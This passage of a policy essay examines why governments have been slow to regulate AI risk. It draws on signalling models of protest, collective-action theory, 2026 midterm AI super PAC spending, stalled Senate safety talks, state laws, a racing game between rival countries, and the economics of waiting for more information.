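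Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two further weaknesses in such promises. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has since gained overwhelming power, and its later leaders may not share the intentions of those who made the promise. Companies have the same problems. The prospect of losing $1 billion through a damaged reputation would stop a company from breaking its word for $100 million, but not for $50 billion, and a new board may feel less bound than the founders did.

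### What a leader can learn from a protest

People with no company to restrain can pay in time, trouble or risk, for instance by joining a protest. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, set out what a leader should conclude from the size of the crowd. The model works as follows:

1. Each citizen has some private information about how well a policy works, and protesting is costly.
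2. Extremists who want the policy changed may protest whatever their information tells them, because they want to push the leader.
3. Moderates who hardly mind either way stay at home.
4. Moderates who care more protest only if their information is bad.
5. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists, estimates how many of these active moderates took part, and changes the policy if that number is above a threshold.

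Suppose a city has 5,000 committed opponents of a policy, who will march whatever its effects, and 20,000 moderates, who will march only if it has harmed them. A sound policy would have harmed 10 percent of the moderates and a bad one 60 percent, so the mayor expects 7,000 marchers if the policy is sound and 17,000 if it is bad. When 16,000 people march, the mayor subtracts the 5,000 committed opponents, infers that about 11,000 moderates marched, and drops the policy. In a second city with 15,000 committed opponents, the same crowd would include only about 1,000 moderates, and the mayor would keep the policy.

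The model also has to explain why moderates march at all, when they could leave it to others. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gives an example with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down a regime. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of taking part, somewhere between 0 and 1. One stable outcome is that everybody with a cost below about 0.28 joins. Each person's participation is then decisive if exactly two of the other nine join, and the chance of that is:

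36 × 0.282² × 0.718⁷ ≈ 0.28

People gain on average by joining if the burden of taking part is below this level. But a situation in which nobody joins is also stable, because a person who expects the other nine to stay at home can't achieve anything alone. Lohmann acknowledges that crowds of hundreds of thousands are much harder to explain this way.

Lohmann's main test was the protests in the East German city of Leipzig, where people demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September to 18 December 1989. More than 300,000 took part on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann examined 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and argued that they revealed information about the regime that had been hidden from the public. Once people knew it, the regime could not survive, and the demonstrations dwindled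 because they had less to reveal. According to Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), no group organised the 9 October gathering, so it would have been hard to dismiss as the work of the usual activists.

The Leipzig record fits the theory well, but it covers only one revolution, and the Soviet Union's unwillingness to intervene could account for much of the outcome. It is also a better test of what citizens learn from each other than of what a leader learns, since the East German leaders were not looking for advice. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995) extends the model to protests on both sides of a question and applies it to demonstrations over the Gulf War.

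AI protests have mostly lacked the unexpected moderates that the leader in Lohmann's model looks for. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence, with hedged demands such as asking company heads to pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of people. A senator who sees 200 people from the AI safety movement outside an office learns almost nothing, because they were always likely to come. The senator would learn more from seeing 200 nurses who had never protested about AI.

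### Company heads who warn and keep building

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies later built more powerful models.

Cynics call the warnings marketing, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. This fits some of the publicity around new models, but Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI was founded. Others think no company can leave the race on its own, because it would lose customers and influence to rivals while the danger remained. The companies often say that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be someone careful. People can sincerely believe this about their own company, but the companies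 cannot all be safer than their rivals.

Each of these readings predicts that a company will both warn and build, which is why the warnings tell officials so little. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A company head would issue a warning with a probability of 80 percent if it were, and 60 percent if it were not, because warnings attract attention. After hearing the warning, the senator's estimate should be:

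(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57 percent

The senator then sees that the company is still building. There is a 90 percent chance it would do that if there were no serious danger, and a 70 percent chance if there were, since it would still be in a race. The senator's estimate falls back to 51 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a reasonable listener could hear an alarming warning, see what the company does, and end up with almost the same estimate as before.

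A company's attitude to binding rules is more informative. A company whose warnings are only marketing should resist rules that reduce its sales, while one trapped in a race should welcome rules that bind everyone. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, but AI companies have also lobbied against regulation. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, which fits the race explanation better than the marketing one, though they gave up little by making the call.

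Some policymakers have doubted even the companies' stated aims. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an AI policy adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress generally did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Policymakers often told Yudkowsky and Soares that the companies had AI under control. Google's chief executive, meanwhile, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it rose, so each side was relying on the other. The account is second-hand and comes from committed campaigners, and Congress's disbelief had probably weakened by late 2026, when some members were proposing to ban superintelligence.

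### Do people discount advice that the speaker ignores?

The best evidence on this question concerns climate scientists. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) summarises two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans that Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published that year. Participants read about a leading climate researcher who advised an audience to fly less and use less energy at home. Different groups read different accounts of the researcher's own habits and rated the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1. When an audience member's question brought up those habits, a researcher with a modest home and a low energy bill scored 0.55 on average, and one with a large home and a high bill scored 0.00. Flying lowered credibility less, perhaps because people saw it as part of the job.

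*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) found that a researcher's high energy use reduced their credibility much more than it reduced support for the policies they recommended. The study gave 3,646 people stories about a researcher who used either little or a lot of energy and who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Credibility averaged 0.51 for the low energy user and 0.07 for the high one, a difference of 22 percent of the scale. For five of the policies, support was only about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale, or 5 percent of its range, when the researcher used a lot of energy. For renewable energy, the difference was too small to rule out chance. In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, researchers who had changed their habits regained most of their credibility.

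The effect on credibility probably carries over to the heads of AI companies, who profit from what they warn about, but the effect on policy may not. A climate scientist asks the public to accept a tax, whereas an AI company head who warns of catastrophe is describing a danger from an industry that the government could regulate. Distrust of that person may therefore lead people to want more regulation. The experiments also did not test lawmakers, and the participants were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

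Attari later wrote in *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that advising researchers to save energy themselves is incomplete advice, because circumstances limit what people can do and there is always something more they could give up. People's conduct is better evidence of what they believe when they had a real choice.

### Letters, resignations and hunger strikes

For most people, signing an open letter involves almost no effort or risk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed a March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer paused. The letter drew much attention, and Britain held the first AI summit that November, but ChatGPT's success had already made AI a political subject.

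Resigning usually costs more than other ways of warning about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about 1.7 million dollars as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he expected to lose his when he refused, and few people would risk that much for a warning they did not believe. His refusal is much weaker evidence that he was right, because the people who resign tend to be the most worried. Many colleagues who have seen the same research stay, although their pay also gives them a reason to.

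Officials can also learn more from some resignations than from others. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. A legislator could take this warning seriously and still not know from it what law to write.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month, and others held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. The London strikers wanted DeepMind's head to promise to stop releasing frontier models if other companies also stopped, but DeepMind made no such promise during the strikes. Hunger strikers risk their health, so their sincerity is hard to doubt, but in Lohmann's model they are the people a leader expects to act whatever happens. The more a protest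 demands of people, the fewer moderates will join it, and the less a leader can learn from it about how widely others share the concern.

The most plausible effect on policy is in whistleblower protection. OpenAI released former staff from their agreements after the press reported on those agreements in May 2024, and weeks later current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. California's SB 53 later gave such staff legal protection. The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it, since legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers. The hunger strikes are harder to connect to the company heads' call for a slowdown a year later, because a series of alarming AI incidents came in between.

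### Other people's calm

People also draw conclusions from those who do nothing. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. Of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 percent did. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in only three groups. If each person had acted as independently as the students who were alone, the chance of at least one report per group would have been:

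1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 percent

Groups were slower even to notice the smoke. People on their own noticed it after about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20, according to the psychology textbook of CNM, a college in New Mexico.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) applies this to AI. He notes that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when they hear one. He thinks they leave because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no comparable event to make it socially safe to worry about AI. A member of Congress who sees hundreds of colleagues ignoring the subject may mistake their inaction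 for hundreds of independent judgments, when most of them are watching one another too.

The bystander effect has held up fairly well. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. However, *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a later analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, and security footage from three countries in which somebody stepped in during nine of ten public conflicts. The crowd may still have made each person in the footage less likely to help, because ten bystanders who each had only a 20 percent chance of helping would produce at least one helper 89 percent of the time. For AI, the more important question is how clear the danger is. The evidence on AI has been ambiguous to most officials, as smoke in a room is, and their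 reluctance to act might fade quickly if the danger became plain.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms in *Beyond fire alarms*. People often ignore alarms, and in one experiment participants kept filling in questionnaires while one rang. Grace thinks alarms help in several smaller ways, for instance by giving people an excuse to leave without seeming afraid, or evidence that is easier to cite than a hunch. Weaker warnings can help in some of the same ways, so a worrying test result or incident report might make it easier for a few more officials to act.

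If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that experts may never agree on what an incident means, because developers have reasons to play down alarming evidence, even to themselves. Officials would therefore have more reason to trust a report from an outside tester who does not gain from the model's release.

### What a failure to stop alone can prove

Company heads may believe their own warnings about AI and still keep building it, although critics often say that anyone who believed them would stop. Suppose five companies are in a race and together create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 9.5 percent if one stopped and to 1 percent if all did. Someone who believed these numbers might refuse to stop alone, since that would achieve little and strengthen four rivals, yet be eager to sign an agreement that stopped all five. Continuing to build is therefore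 very weak evidence of what such a person believes, just as a scientist who flies to conferences may sincerely want a tax on flying.

This is the reason for the conditional promise that the London strikers asked for. A sincere company would risk little by making it, because the company would have to stop only if its rivals did too. An insincere company could also make the promise safely if it expected its rivals never to agree, so the promise alone would prove little. A refusal would be more revealing, unless the company could explain why it did not trust anyone to check that its rivals had stopped.

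Competition is a much weaker excuse for skipping precautions that a company can take without its rivals. A company can let outside testers examine a model, report its own incidents, or adopt more of the internal precautions on Shlegeris's list, all without stopping development. These steps might slow it down a little, but officials have much better reason to doubt a company that warns of extinction and will not accept even a short delay than one that only refuses to stop alone.

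## The view that organised interests and rivalry between states block action

Many political scientists think governments neglect shared dangers because the few who would pay for a precaution fight harder than the many who would benefit. AI companies, for example, may resist even a short delay because it costs them money. A related argument is that no government wants to hold back while its rivals press ahead. On both accounts, useful measures can fail even if everyone judges the danger correctly and nobody is trying to impress anyone.

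### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson attacked the assumption that people with a common interest will work together for it. People who would all gain from a law face the same collective-action problem as governments do over global safety, because each can leave the work to others. A self-interested member will pay for the whole effort alone only if:

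member's share of the benefit × total benefit > cost of the effort

Suppose a safety rule would cost AI companies 500 million dollars in all, and the largest company would bear 40 percent of that, or 200 million dollars. That company would gain by spending 50 million dollars on a campaign that was sure to defeat the rule, even if no other company contributed. If the rule lowered every American's risk of death by one in 10,000, it would be worth about 1,000 dollars to each person and 340 billion dollars to the public, 680 times what it would cost the companies. But if one person's letter to Congress raised the rule's chances by one in 100 million, writing it would be worth only a thousandth of a cent to that person, so the company would have a selfish reason to act and members of the public would not.

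Olson knew that large groups sometimes organise. Professional associations, for instance, attract members with insurance and journals that outsiders do not get. A campaign against catastrophe has few such benefits to offer, so it depends on people who care about the cause for its own sake, or on a few donors rich enough to fund it themselves.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits, most fully in *Political Organizations* (1973) and *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The grid below gives his name for the politics of each kind of policy, with an example.

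| | Many people gain | A few gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian: public pensions | Client: farm subsidies |
| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial: car safety rules | Interest-group: labour law |

AI safety rules are in the same category as car safety rules, because a few developers would pay for them and everyone would be a little safer. Wilson called the politics of such rules entrepreneurial because somebody has to organise on behalf of beneficiaries who will not organise themselves, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. He therefore expected such rules to pass occasionally, often after a scandal. A federal law that only cancelled state AI safety rules would be client politics, because a few companies would gain and the public would lose a protection that most people have never heard of.

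DNA screening only partly fits the theory. The large DNA makers already pay for screening, and a legal requirement would make their competitors pay for it too, so the large makers have some reason to want one. Olson's argument can explain why hardly anybody campaigned for a requirement, but no powerful group opposed one.

### The industry's money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It consists of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave 25 million dollars each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules.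 Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), says such spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave Public First 1 million dollars, and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The safety side got round Olson's problem by finding a few donors willing to pay for everybody. The advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), put the gifts from AI developers, their leaders and investors at more than 180 million dollars.

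AI super PACs on all sides spent 79 million dollars on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count published two days after the election, before the groups had filed their final reports. That is roughly 2 percent of all outside spending on the congressional races. Leading the Future started with about 100 million dollars and ended with just over 20 million, but it cannot have spent the whole difference on those seats, because the 79 million includes about 15 million that Public First spent on a single candidate. The rest is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group routed more than 30 million dollars through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

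That single candidate was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and he lost even though Public First spent more to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not win the nomination for an opponent of regulation.

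Leading the Future then spent about 10 million dollars on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost. Stan puts this spending at 4.8 million dollars, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly 4.1 million. The donors had lost enthusiasm even before the vote. Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second 25 million dollars and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

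### What the money bought

Election results are a poor measure of what such spending achieves. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, on which the AI networks modelled themselves, boasted of backing winners in 92 percent of its races. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Losses can mislead too. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and almost any group that favoured Republicans did badly. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, the Republicans' main Senate super PAC put 3 percent of its general-election money behind winners, while one of the Democrats' super PACs put 100 percent, so Graham's defeat may have had little to do with AI.

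Voters may also not have known that AI was at issue. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate's victory after such advertisements does not show what voters think about AI, but the candidate knows who paid for them.

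The evidence that money buys access to politicians is stronger than the evidence that it buys their votes. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group told offices that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. But a 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues of about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress found that in three cases out of four, the money had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect.

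Leading the Future may have its greatest influence on lawmakers it never opposes. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might drop a bill, and no filing would record it. But fear of the industry's money did not stop every politician. In July, a month after Bores lost, Illinois's governor signed a law requiring audits.

The donations also give some reason to doubt that the measures are cheap. Two investors gave 50 million dollars to a campaign against state rules, which seems odd if publishing safety plans and reporting incidents would cost a large developer at most 20 million dollars a year. The investors may have worried more about other state AI laws, or expected a modest rule to lead to a strict one. If not, they must have thought the measures would cost far more than advocates say.

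### Anthropic's bill

Some AI developers ask for rules and then try to write the rules themselves. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

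Anthropic's version would make the government go to court before blocking a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale while the judges deliberated. Under the draft that senators had discussed in September, the government could block a model first and the company could then challenge the decision in court, as Stan reported. The model would stay off the market during the challenge. Anthropic's version would also require evidence that the catastrophe was imminent, which would be hard to show for a model that had not yet done any harm.

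The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit. Large companies can gain from rules with fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. An essay in Just Security suggests that the largest AI companies may want regulation partly for this reason. But a company that genuinely feared catastrophe might also draft a weak bill because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. Anthropic's motive can't be determined from the bill alone, but its response to a stronger bill with a real chance of passing could reveal it. A company that drafted a weak bill only because it thought a stronger one couldn't pass would probably support the stronger bill, while a company protecting its position would probably oppose it.

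### Why the Senate talks stalled

On 10 September 2026, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on the bill.

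One disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Republicans emphasised a role for industry. The choice of agency also affects which senators keep control of the subject, because Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department and its AI safety researchers. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run the tests instead, and pressed for a vote on their own bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations, so a deal with Klobuchar might not have satisfied the committee's Democrats. These divisions made agreement harder, but there is little evidence that rivalry between committees alone stopped the talks.

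The override of state laws was a more basic obstacle. Cantwell opposed it if the federal standard was too weak, and Republicans needed some Democratic votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require. Suppose laws are scored from 0 to 10 for strictness, and the strongest state laws score 4. Democrats might give those up for a federal standard of at least 6, but if the president would sign nothing above 3, no bill could satisfy both sides.

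President Trump's position was close to that. In mid-September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, Roll Call reported. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium. Senators were being asked to take a difficult vote, weeks before an election, on a bill that the House might ignore and the president might veto. Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

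Industry influence is visible in these talks, but its effect is hard to isolate. A lobbyist took part in them, and Leading the Future had campaigned for the override. But the industry was divided, and the heads of two leading developers were calling for a slowdown that month. The president's opposition and the election calendar could have stalled the bill without lobbying, unless lobbying had persuaded the president to oppose it.

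### Why states could act when Congress did not

California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws although much of the industry opposed them. This refutes any claim that concentrated interests always win, but Wilson never made that claim, and the number of states gives his policy entrepreneurs many chances. If 20 states each considered a bill with a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is:

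1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

A developer that sells its model nationwide cannot easily avoid the law of a large state, so the industry has to block regulation in nearly every state. A single federal law would override all the state laws it failed to block, which helps explain why the industry wants one so much.

Opponents also weakened bills they could not stop. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature set the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act at 10 million dollars, and the governor negotiated it down to 1 million. Organised interests may therefore do more to explain why AI laws are weak than why they are lacking.

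### When rivals race

Johnson's remark about China rests on an argument about states that would hold even without corporate lobbying. Each government may prefer all countries being careful to all countries racing, and still decide to race. Its decision depends on how much it would gain from a lead and how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

In a simple model, two countries each choose between restraint and racing. AI is worth 50 to each if both make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other 20. The chance of a catastrophe that hurts both is 2 percent if neither races, 12 percent if one does and 20 percent if both do. If each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, a country that races alone can expect 80 − 0.12 × 200 = 56. The table gives its expected result for three sizes of loss.

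| What the two countries do | Loss of 200 | Loss of 350 | Loss of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 46 | 43 | 42 |
| This country races alone | 56 | 38 | 32 |
| This country restrains itself alone | −4 | −22 | −28 |
| Both race | 10 | −20 | −30 |

With a loss of 200, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 56 instead of 46 if the rival shows restraint, and 10 instead of −4 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 10 each, although they would have got 46 each if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its word.

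With a loss of 350, a country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It will restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than about 29 percent, so inspections or even credible reassurance could be enough to persuade it. With a loss of 400, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and neither country needs a treaty. Rivalry therefore causes the most trouble between governments that take the danger seriously but not seriously enough to stop alone. A government that calls the danger a hoax would race even without rivals.

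### Chatham House on the deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the British research institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that rivalry has made binding international rules close to impossible for now. According to the report, the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to the inner workings of its models. Other countries fear losing investment or access to the technology, and international bodies cannot enforce rules on the United States or China.

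Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. They point to the nuclear safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl accident and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would block them. They do not want a crisis and warn that past ones often produced poor rules, so they recommend drafting treaties and giving public AI safety institutes emergency roles in advance.

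In the game above, a crisis could raise the loss that governments expect from 200 to 350 and make mutual restraint possible. But if an AI-assisted attack showed how powerful a leading country could become, governments might raise their estimate of the gain from racing alone from 30 to 45. Even with a loss of 350, racing alone would then be worth 53, compared with 43 for joint restraint. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the crisis looks like an accident or like a weapon that worked. Chatham House's examples all come from fields where a crisis did lead to rules, so they cannot show that a crisis is necessary. The treaty to protect the ozone layer is an obvious case to weigh against them.

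Rivals have agreed limits on other weapons too, including nuclear missiles during the Cold War, partly because they faced the same choice year after year. With a loss of 200, a country that secretly breaks an agreement gains 10 in the first year (56 − 46), but loses 36 in every later year (46 − 10) once its rival finds out and races too. Even a fairly impatient government would keep the agreement if it expected to be caught. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites. Software is easy to hide, but the large data centres that train AI models are easier to find, and inspectors could examine hardware, according to Just Security. But if one year's lead in AI were enough to dominate a rival permanently, the threat of future retaliation would no longer deter cheating.

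Rivalry between states, like competition between companies, is a much weaker excuse for skipping the least burdensome measures. A 90-day review before release could matter to a country whose lead is only a few months, but American companies can report incidents and protect whistleblowers without falling behind China.

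## The view that waiting is reasonable

The explanations so far all assume that governments should have moved faster on AI. Some economists, computer scientists and officials disagree. They think a government that understands a technology poorly can reasonably wait until it knows more, and that some of what looks like neglect was a decision to wait.

### Experts who disagree

Legislators who ask leading researchers whether AI could be catastrophic get opposite answers. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, resigned from Google to speak freely about the threat to humanity. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have also won the award, have dismissed such fears as overblown.

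Many AI researchers also doubt that current methods will lead to very powerful AI. In a survey published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites the survey in arguing that officials should deal with more urgent harms first. Part of its case was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician, but a year later they were doing a growing share of that research at the leading companies. The survey also asked about general intelligence, which a model doesn't need in order to be dangerously good at hacking.

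Delay makes sense if time will settle the question and a mistaken rule would be hard to undo. Disagreement alone does not favour delay. For example, patients usually go ahead with a biopsy when their doctors disagree about a lump.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test their models and has two possible testing standards. Each has a 50 percent chance of being the one that works, and in two years researchers will know which. Setting up either standard costs 60 million dollars. The right one prevents 20 million dollars of harm a year, and the wrong one prevents nothing. The legislature counts costs and benefits over the next ten years.

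If it waits, it pays once and gets eight years of protection, a net benefit of 100 million dollars (160 − 60). If it acts now and chooses correctly, it gains 140 million (200 − 60). If it chooses wrongly, it has to switch after two years and pay twice, and gains only 40 million (160 − 120). On average, acting now is worth:

0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 40 = 90 million dollars

The legislature does better by waiting, even though the rule is well worth having. Acting now brings an even chance of two extra years of protection, with an expected value of $20 million, but also an even chance of paying another $60 million, an expected cost of $30 million. The table changes one assumption at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars.

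| Change to the example | Expected gain from acting now | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Nobody can recall models released in the first two years, and they do 10 of harm a year for the next eight | 60 | 30 | Act |
| 40 percent of the ten years' harm comes in the first two | 40 | 30 | Act |
| Setting up a standard costs 20 | 20 | 10 | Act |

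With the other numbers unchanged, the legislature should act if more than 30 percent of the harm is likely to come in the first two years, or if a standard costs less than 40 million to set up. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for the cheapest measures, because adopting one by mistake wastes the least money.

The economist Robert Pindyck worked through a similar problem for pollution in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001). In his main example, a policy costs 2 billion dollars and prevents 2.5 billion dollars of expected damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. It is still better, by 87 million dollars, to wait ten years and learn how harmful the pollutant is. But if the pollution clears at 1 percent a year instead of 2, and so is harder to reverse, acting at once is better by 162 million dollars.

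One of Pindyck's results supports those who cite expert disagreement as a reason to wait. When he widened the range of possible harm but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. With a wider range, the good outcome is better, so society would regret an unnecessary policy more. Waiting has this advantage only if it reveals how severe the harm is while society can still act. Society can usually still act on pollution after waiting, but it could not act after an extinction.

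Whether waiting is reasonable depends largely on which comes faster, knowledge or harm. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when they learn slowly and sudden, irreversible changes may come soon. For AI, the answer therefore depends on timelines, which are disputed.

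Releasing a technology can be as hard to undo as passing a rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that gains more from an irreversible technology, or suffers less from its harms, than society does. The regulator's safest policy is to cap how fast the company can expand the technology and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. Guerreiro and colleagues would let the regulator require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide on wider release. In these models, the developer often has to wait. A legislator who wants more information before passing a rule therefore needs to explain why the company should not also wait for it before releasing its technology.

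### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against hurried regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will change society over decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

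Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Methods can improve suddenly while use spreads slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to rearrange them around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One sepsis-detection tool did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved itself on lesser ones, so an AI that badly misread its instructions would fail long before it could do catastrophic damage.

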